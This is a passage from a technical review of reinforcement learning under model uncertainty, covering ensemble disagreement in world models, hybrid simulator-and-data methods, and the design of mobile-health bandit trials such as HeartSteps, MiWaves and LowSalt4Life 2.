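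Singh traces part of the problem to the ensemble's design. The five members share one large network and differ only in small output layers, so 89% of each member's parameters are identical to the others'. Singh trained some members with a shared network and others with fully separate networks, then tested both groups on two episodes kept out of training. At one step, the squared error with separate networks was still 2.6 times what the members' spread implied, compared with 7.6 times with a shared network.

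The published code also feeds all five members their average prediction at every step, which keeps their predictions close together. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised the share of errors within one standard deviation from 4.6% to 33% over 100 steps.

Rescaling the spread separately for each forecast length brought the share of the published model's errors within one standard deviation back to 68%. But over 100 steps, only 84% of errors then fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%, so large errors were still more common than the spread implied. Results for Singh's own models on unseen episodes were mixed. Singh trained no policies, so the effect on an agent is unknown. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that good calibration on average doesn't guarantee good calibration in rare, dangerous situations.

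How well disagreement ranks errors also depends on the model and the actions. For five predictors built on fixed image features, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* reports a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.68 when the actions came from a task policy, but 0.03 when they were random. For two other kinds of model, tested on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar situations, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a measure of distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking for the five predictors and slightly worsened it for the other two kinds of model.

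The 0.68 is for errors in the encoded features. It may overstate how well disagreement predicts physical mistakes, because Khan and Šiljak found that disagreement ranks feature errors far better than errors in the block's position.

In long rollouts, disagreement can fall while errors grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a recurrent world model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images. On four control tasks, they simulated 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement started high in rollouts from unfamiliar states but soon dropped to the level of those from familiar ones, while errors in the predicted body positions kept growing. The model's predictions appear to drift back toward situations common in training, where the ensemble members agree. The model also overestimated rewards.

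Berger and colleagues compared this with an ensemble that predicts positions and velocities directly. In their example, its predictions from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and high disagreement revealed the problem. In familiar conditions, disagreement in Khan and Šiljak's ensemble kept rising over 50 steps but became a poor guide to which predictions were worst.

### Separating random outcomes from lack of knowledge

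In many ensembles, each member predicts both an average next state and a variance. The variance estimates how random the environment is, and the spread of the averages estimates uncertainty about the model. Methods such as MBPO simulate each step by sampling from a randomly chosen member, so the simulated states vary for both reasons. If the environment's variance is 4 and the members' averages have a variance of 1, the simulated states have a variance of 5, and the excess builds up over a rollout.

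Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called Infoprop to remove this excess. Infoprop treats the sampled state as a noisy reading of the true next state and pulls it toward the ensemble's average. In one dimension, let σ² be the environment's variance, δ² the variance between members, m the ensemble's average and x the sampled state. The corrected state then has

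mean = m + [σ² / (σ² + δ²)] × (x − m) and variance = σ²δ² / (σ² + δ²).

With m = 10 and x = 13, the mean is 12.4 and the variance is 0.8. Across many samples, the corrected states have a total variance of 4, which matches the environment. The variance of 0.8 reflects how much uncertainty the model's lack of knowledge leaves in this step. Infoprop ends a rollout if this uncertainty is too large in one step or adds up to too much over several.

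On the one-legged Hopper robot, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real data, while MBPO's 11-step rollouts spread out widely. Agents trained with Infoprop clearly outperformed MBPO on several simulated robots, but training was unstable on a simulated humanoid.

Infoprop assumes that the ensemble's average has negligible bias. On the wet floor in the earlier example, the members' predictions are nearly the same, so Infoprop would treat a prediction that is wrong by 15 cm as reliable.

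It also assumes that the members don't underestimate the environment's randomness. Singh found that the four-legged robot's model breaks this assumption because of how it was trained. If a member predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the true outcome is y, the training procedure samples a value from the prediction and penalises its squared error. On average, this penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ².

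The penalty is smallest at σ = 0, however random the environment is. In a test with known noise, the learned standard deviation was 22 times too small. In Infoprop's formula, a σ² near zero makes the remaining variance nearly zero, so the method would continue a rollout even if the ensemble members strongly disagreed.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses Infoprop's one-step limit to decide where a safety filter can trust the model. The filter overrides actions that would lead to failure or into uncertain regions. On a cart-and-pole task and a walking robot, it reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established methods. Eisele and colleagues note that this safety carries over to the real environment only if the model is accurate wherever it is certain.

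### Penalising disagreement during planning

Ensemble disagreement might improve decisions even if it is an unreliable sign of model error. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* with a planner that simulates many action sequences, keeps those predicted to end closest to the goal and refines them over 30 rounds. They added a penalty for disagreement to each sequence's score and left the world model unchanged.

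Disagreement here was the spread of four predictions from a single network, each made with different units randomly switched off. These predictions therefore have even more in common than those of separately trained ensemble members.

The next table gives the success rate without a penalty and the change in that rate, in percentage points, at four penalty weights. Each figure is an average over 100 runs of 50 episodes.

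| Task | No penalty | Weight 3 | Weight 10 | Weight 20 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 84.5% | −1.4 | −2.1 | −4.7 | −13.4 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 86.2% | +1.4 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 78.1% | −0.5 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +3.3 |
| Cube (handling a cube) | 67.6% | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

The penalty raised success at some weights on three tasks but lowered it at every weight on TwoRoom. The best weight for Reacher was the worst for TwoRoom and PushT, so a designer would have to tune the weight for each task and would gain a few points at most.

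Rewarding disagreement did far more harm, lowering success by 3 to 55 points at a weight of 10. Disagreement therefore seems to contain some information about which plans are bad, but the planner may already avoid most of them without a penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using disagreement to stop planning before the planner began to exploit the model's errors. On Cube, success was 71% after ten rounds of refinement but 61% after 30. Success there did not reach 71% with any of the disagreement limits they tried, and one limit cut success on PushT from over 90% to 69%.

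In another experiment, they removed all training episodes that entered one corner of TwoRoom and then set goals there. The penalty raised success by 20 percentage points for one trained model and lowered it by 4 for another. Avoiding uncertain regions can't reliably help when the goal lies inside one. For the second model, further training on new observations raised success from 37% to 56%. Part of that gain may not come from learning the missing transitions, because training on the same observations with shuffled outcomes also raised success, to 46%.

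## Experiments and health studies that rely on an imperfect simulator or prior

Ensemble disagreement measures the uncertainty of a model learned from the agent's own data. A hand-built simulator or an earlier study can be wrong for other reasons, such as a false physical assumption or a change in the patient population. Drawing more transitions from either one doesn't reduce that error. The ideal mixing weight depends on the size of the error, which the designer rarely knows. The cancer-simulator experiments avoided this problem because the simulator served as the true environment.

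### Weighting or correcting simulated transitions

H2O, a method that Niu and colleagues published in 2022, estimates how realistic each simulated transition is. It trains two classifiers to tell real transitions from simulated ones. One classifier receives the state, the action and the next state, while the other receives only the state and the action. By Bayes' rule,

T_real(s′ | s, a) / T_sim(s′ | s, a) = (odds that s, a, s′ is real) / (odds that s, a is real).

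Suppose the full classifier gives a simulated transition a 20% chance of being real (odds of 0.25), and the other classifier gives its state and action a 50% chance (odds of 1). The ratio is 0.25, so the real environment would produce this next state only a quarter as often as the simulator does, and H2O multiplies the transition's training error by 0.25. If both classifiers gave 20%, the ratio would be 1. The transition would then look unusual only because the recorded data rarely contain that action in that state, which isn't evidence against the simulator.

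H2O also uses these ratios to estimate the simulator's mismatch for each state-action pair. It lowers Q for simulated pairs, most strongly where the mismatch is large, and raises Q for recorded ones. It therefore combines weighting with pessimism. The classifiers can only measure the mismatch near recorded data, and elsewhere they extrapolate.

A designer can also correct the simulator instead of weighting its output. Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit (2024), in *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators*, built a method called HyMOPO that does this. It runs every recorded state and action through the simulator and trains an ensemble of networks to predict the remaining error:

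next state = simulator's prediction + correction(s, a).

If the simulator predicts a height of 0.4 for a robot's body and the recorded height is 0.5, the networks learn to add 0.1 in that situation. The agent then trains on short rollouts from the corrected simulator, as in MOPO. If the simulator is useless, learning the correction is about as hard as learning the whole transition model from data.

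### Poor data can spoil a useful simulator

Linial and colleagues tested both hybrid methods on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. They introduced one fault at a time into a copy of its simulator and treated the original as the real environment. The faults were doubled gravity, friction cut to 30%, noisy sensors, a missing state variable, and noise in the robot's actions. The recorded data came from D4RL.

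The next table gives scores for the dataset in which the robot moved at random. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and each is an average over three training runs.

| Fault in the simulator | TD3, simulator only | SAC, simulator only | MOPO, data only | H2O, both | HyMOPO, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | 35 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Reduced friction | 45 | 66 | 36 | 30 | 40 |
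| Slight sensor noise | 75 | 80 | 36 | 44 | 38 |
| Strong sensor noise | 49 | 46 | 36 | 33 | 33 |
| Less important variable missing | 48 | 83 | 36 | 25 | 36 |
| More important variable missing | 63 | 64 | 36 | 22 | 40 |
| Slight action noise | 79 | 82 | 36 | 33 | 41 |
| Strong action noise | 68 | 63 | 36 | 24 | 37 |

Under seven of the eight faults, both agents that trained only in the faulty simulator beat both hybrid methods. The gap between the weaker simulator-only agent and the better hybrid ranged from 5 to 37 points.

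HyMOPO scored between 33 and 41 throughout, close to MOPO's 36, even with simulators in which SAC alone learned to score above 80. This is probably because its rollouts last only five steps and start from recorded states. The recorded robot moved at random and never got into a run, so HyMOPO hardly uses the simulator to learn about running.

With better data, HyMOPO often did better than either source alone. On data from a moderately good policy, it scored 73 with doubled gravity and 74 with reduced friction, compared with 66 for MOPO. Some of this gain may come from the uncertainty penalty, which Linial and colleagues set to zero for HyMOPO. On data that also included an expert's runs, HyMOPO scored 95 and 99, while H2O scored 41 and 19. IQL, which uses no simulator, scored 94 on the same data.

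Ideally, a hybrid method does at least as well as the better of its two sources. In these results, neither method does so reliably. A designer who can't test policies in the real environment also has no direct way to tell which source is better.

### When the recorded data are wrong

Both hybrid methods evaluate the simulator by how well it matches the data. This can fail if the people who made the recorded decisions used information that was not recorded, a problem called hidden confounding.

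In a drug version of an example by Linial and colleagues, a new drug helps 25% of frail patients and 50% of robust ones, while an old drug helps 17% and 33%. Doctors give the new drug only to frail patients, who make up a third of all patients, and the record doesn't include frailty.

| Drug | Success rate in the record | Success rate if every patient received it |
|---|---|---|
| New | 25% | 42% |
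| Old | 33% | 28% |

The new drug is better for both groups but looks worse in the records, and more records of the same kind wouldn't correct this. A correct simulator would predict 42% for the new drug. A method that compares this with the recorded 25% would count the gap as simulator error and give the simulator less weight.

Linial and colleagues created a similar problem on HalfCheetah by deleting one of the variables the recorded agent had used from the data. The "medium" data below come from a moderately good policy, and the "medium-expert" data add an expert's runs.

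| Fault | H2O, medium | H2O, medium-expert | HyMOPO, medium | HyMOPO, medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity in the simulator | 51 | 41 | 73 | 95 |
| Important variable missing from the simulator | 44 | 34 | 53 | 80 |
| Doubled gravity, and the same variable missing from the data | 35 | 19 | 35 | 27 |

Removing the variable from the data lowered HyMOPO's scores much more than removing it from the simulator. The bottom row also includes the gravity fault, but HyMOPO performed well with that fault alone. On the medium-expert data with the variable missing, HyMOPO scored 27 even with the simulator as an additional source of information, while TD3+BC, which uses no simulator, scored 74.

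### Guarantees when the transitions have shifted

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) proved in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* how much an agent with a finite table of states can gain from data collected in a different environment, such as a simulator or an outdated version of the real one. The two environments must have the same states, actions and rewards. For each state-action pair, the designer must also supply a limit ν(s, a) on the shift, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.30 in one environment and 0.75 and 0.25 in the other, the shift is 0.1.

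For each pair, the algorithm makes one value estimate from the real data alone and another from all the data together. Pooling N real observations with N_src from the other environment is the same as mixing with ε = N_src / (N_src + N). The pooled estimate has less sampling error, but the algorithm has to allow for the shift by adding

ε × H × ν(s, a)

to its margin of error, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

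Suppose H is 20 and the agent has 10 real observations of a pair and 90 from the simulator, so ε is 0.9. Simplified to H divided by the square root of the number of observations, the sampling margin is 6.3 for the real data and 2 for the pooled data. With a shift of 0.01, the pooled margin rises to only 2.2, so the simulator's data help. With a shift of 0.5, it rises to 11, so the real data alone give the better estimate.

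While the agent is learning, the algorithm uses optimistic estimates and takes the lower of the two. To choose a final policy, it uses pessimistic estimates and takes the higher. In both cases it keeps the estimate with the tighter limit. With high probability, and apart from constants and logarithms, the final policy's loss is at most

H × min{ √(SA/K), Hν_max + √( S / (N_traj/C + K/A) ) }.

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, K is the number of real episodes, N_traj is the number of episodes from the other environment, and ν_max is the largest shift. C measures how poorly those episodes cover the situations the best policy would reach. The part before the comma is the limit for an agent that uses only real data, so the guarantee is never worse than that agent's.

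Pooling real and simulated data improves the guarantee only if the shift is very small. With 16 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 1,000 real episodes, 10,000 simulated ones and C = 4, the limit is 5.1 from real data alone and 1.5 from pooled data with no shift. A shift of 0.01 adds 4 to the pooled limit, raising it to 5.5. More simulated episodes wouldn't reduce the added 4, because it depends only on the shift and the horizon. Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound of nearly the same form, so in the worst case no algorithm could do much better.

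The limit on the shift is the hardest assumption to meet in practice. Earlier researchers proved that for problems with a single decision, biased data can't guarantee an improvement unless the designer knows something about the bias. Wu and colleagues argue that the same holds for longer problems. They also give a version that tries several guesses at the shift and favours those that perform well. Its guarantee on the total reward lost during learning can be worse than that of an agent without simulated data by a factor of H√(SA), which is 160 in this example.

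Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms in a grid with 16 states. A move succeeded 95% of the time in the real environment and 75%, 45% or 25% of the time in the other environment. At all three levels, their algorithm lost less reward during learning than one that used only real data. Pooling the data without allowing for the shift could make the final policy much worse. However, they set the scale of the uncertainty margins to 0.01, far below the values in the proofs, so the good results at large shifts don't directly confirm the guarantees.

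### Simulators of patients

In medicine, a simulator fitted to patient data is often called a digital twin. Doctors would use it to compare treatment plans, but it is usually trained to minimise the error in predicting the next state. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) proved that if no available model can match the true transitions exactly, the model with the smallest such error always ranks some policies wrongly under some rewards.

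They illustrate this with two simulators of diabetes and three insulin plans: high, low and adaptive. A plan's value is how long the patient's glucose stays in the healthy range. The simulator with the smaller prediction error ranks the adaptive plan last. The less accurate simulator correctly ranks that plan first, because the glucose levels it predicts fall on the correct side of the range's limits.

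Their remedy is to estimate each policy's value directly from the data with fitted-Q evaluation, then train the simulator to match the resulting ranking of policies as well as predict the next states. On a set of control tasks, this more than halved the value lost by choosing a policy with the simulator, but raised the squared prediction error by 17%. The method depends on the fitted-Q ranking, which is estimated from the same data used to train the simulator, so any hidden confounding in that data would affect both.

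### Why mobile-health algorithms plan for the short term

Many health apps use reinforcement learning to decide when to send prompts, such as a suggestion to take a walk. Most of these algorithms are contextual bandits, which optimize only the immediate reward and so have a planning discount factor of zero.

Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) give several reasons for using a bandit in *reBandit*. Each participant makes few decisions, and the outcomes are noisy, so estimates of the next state's value are unreliable. A bandit needs only a model of the reward. It also takes less computation, is more stable and is easier for health researchers to check, which matters because they can't change the algorithm once a trial has started.

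The first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, shows how imprecise long-term estimates can be. The trial enrolled 44 inactive adults, and the app could send each a suggestion five times a day for 42 days, which gives up to 9,240 decisions in total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Liao and colleagues used the data to estimate the long-run effect of three policies. Compared with no suggestions, a policy that based suggestions on the participant's location raised average log steps by an estimated 0.19, or about 21% more steps. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 2% to an increase of 49%.

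A zero discount factor ignores the delayed harm that prompts can cause. Suppose a message adds 1 point of engagement today but has a 10% chance of annoying the participant into ignoring the app, which would lose 20 points later. On average the message loses 1 point, but a bandit would keep sending it. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 2 from the reward for each message would fix this if the designer knew the right penalty. Ghosh and colleagues likewise adjust the reward to account for delayed effects instead of planning further ahead.

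### Testing whether actions have later effects

An agent can test, as it learns, whether its actions affect only the immediate reward. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares the hypothesis that the probabilities of each next state are the same for every action, in which case a bandit algorithm is enough, with the hypothesis that each action has its own transition probabilities. The agent calculates the probability of the bandit hypothesis from the data and the designer's prior belief. At the start of each episode, it chooses a bandit algorithm with that probability and otherwise plans over the full horizon.

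The results below are for a simple case with one starting state, two actions (message or no message), two next states (engaged or not), ten observations of each action, and a uniform prior on the transition probabilities.

| Engaged after a message | Engaged after no message | Probability of the bandit hypothesis, prior of 50% | Probability of the bandit hypothesis, prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
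| 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 64% | 94% |
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 16% | 63% |

The prior belief sets how strong the regularisation is. If the designer starts at 90%, the agent needs stronger evidence before it plans ahead. But enough data can overturn any prior below 100%, whereas an agent with a fixed discount factor of zero may never learn the best policy.

The designer can also restrict the test to state variables that actions could plausibly change. A message may affect a participant's engagement but not the weather, so testing the weather would only slow the agent down.

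Zhang and colleagues simulated River Swim and a version of it in which every next state was equally likely, so actions had no delayed effects. In that version, their method lost less reward than full-horizon planning. In problems with delayed effects, it learned the best policy, often with losses close to those of full-horizon planning. They tested the method only in simulations whose states fit in a small table.

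### Keeping or replacing an earlier study's policy

A designer may also have a policy from an earlier study. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing Policy Regularization*, use a statistical test to decide, for each state, whether to keep that policy or rely on what the agent has learned in the new study. The method regularises the policy instead of the transition model. *Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a dissertation covering this work, presents it as a way to benefit from earlier data while adapting to differences between the two studies. For example, the earlier policy may still be useful in the morning even if participants now respond differently in the evening.

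The earlier paper *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) describes such a test for fixed datasets. Its method starts from the expert's action, draws many plausible environments from the posterior distribution, and switches to the learned action only if that action is better in a large majority of them.

Suppose the expert's action has an estimated value of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an alternative has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the alternative is better is about 69%. An agent that requires a probability of 95% to switch would keep the expert's action. If more data cut the alternative's standard deviation to 0.3 and left its estimate at 5, the probability would rise to about 96% and the agent would switch.

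With a test like this, a wrong default is hardest to correct where people have rarely tried anything else. The chosen action stays the same until the evidence crosses the threshold, whereas a mixing weight changes an estimate gradually.

### What the trials did

**MiWaves.** The MiWaves trial, described in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024), tested an app for reducing cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. It ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants. The algorithm decided twice a day for 30 days whether to send each participant a message. The reward ranged from 0, for not opening the app, to 3, for completing a check-in and reporting that an earlier message had been useful or at least worth thinking about.

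The algorithm used a linear model of this reward with three yes-or-no inputs: recent engagement, time of day and recent cannabis use. The team set the model's prior from earlier data, and this prior determined the chance of sending a message before the trial produced any data. Each participant's coefficients were the sum of a shared part and a personal part, so the algorithm could treat a new participant much like the average one and personalise its choices as data arrived. The prior applied to rewards, so the algorithm did not need a transition model for planning.

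Before the trial, Ghosh and colleagues compared the algorithm with common alternatives in a simulator built from an earlier study. It performed as well as the alternatives or better, with a larger advantage when simulated participants differed more from one another. Because both the simulator and the prior relied on earlier data, this comparison gives little evidence about how the algorithm would perform if those data misrepresented the new participants.

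**LowSalt4Life 2** is a trial that aims to reduce salt intake among adults with high blood pressure. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm for an app-based mHealth* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) explains the design. When a participant arrives at a grocery store or restaurant, the app may send a notification. The algorithm's reward is whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes, and the algorithm gives no weight to later effects.

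The team expected only two to four such arrivals a week, so each participant would provide about 16 to 32 decisions before the algorithm's first update at two months. It updates again at four months. Its priors shrink every effect toward zero, most strongly for interactions, such as a notification working better on cold weekends. They mainly keep the model stable when data are scarce and, unlike the MiWaves prior, don't favour any pattern from an earlier study.

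Gonzalez and colleagues compared three sizes of reward model in simulation. The smallest did best when the effect of notifications was the same in every context, but much worse than the others when the effect varied. The model used in the trial, which adds interactions only where the data are varied enough, performed between the other two when the effect was constant and about as well as the largest when it varied. The largest model took over 14 days per simulation, so they ran it on only five datasets in each setting. All three models accounted for only the immediate reward.

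**A planned activity trial.** *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses data from an earlier trial more cautiously. It fits one model to all the earlier participants to get the prior mean, and sets the prior variance from the differences between participants. The paper's evaluation sets the means of the Q-function priors to zero and multiplies their variance by ten, but keeps the original means of the priors used to track participants' states.

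In a simple Gaussian model, multiplying a prior's variance by ten makes the prior worth a tenth as many observations. A prior worth 20 observations would then be worth 2, and its weight after 20 real observations would be 9% instead of 50%. Moving the mean to zero also removes the earlier trial's evidence about which action is better. These changes limit the harm from a wrong prior but also lose much of the benefit of a good one.

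### No trial compared the regularisers

None of these trials compared regularisers. Veeva's *Pilot Project 1 Feasibility Pilot of a JITAI to Reduce Cannabis Use* lists all 122 MiWaves participants in one group, and the official registry entry, *An App to Reduce Cannabis Use Among Emerging Adults*, describes randomisation only between sending a message and not sending one. The data can therefore help estimate the effect of a message, but no group used a different prior or a longer planning horizon.

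LowSalt4Life 2 randomly assigns participants to the app alone or the app with notifications, and after two months it randomly moves half of the notification group to the personalised algorithm. If the personalised group does better, the cause could be any part of the algorithm, including its priors, its 30-minute reward or its choice of inputs.

The use of bandits and informative priors in these trials shows that researchers find them practical, but it doesn't show that they lead to better health than planning further ahead or starting without a prior. The coupon experiment at JD Logistics did compare a learned discount factor with a standard algorithm, but it had about a million users.

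Detecting a difference between policies in a health trial would probably take far more participants than these studies had. In HeartSteps, the estimated difference between the location-based policy and always sending a suggestion was 0.03 in log steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.22. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of participants, a trial would need about 2,000 people, rather than 44, for the interval around a difference of that size to just exclude zero. Two regularisers that lead to similar policies could differ by even less.
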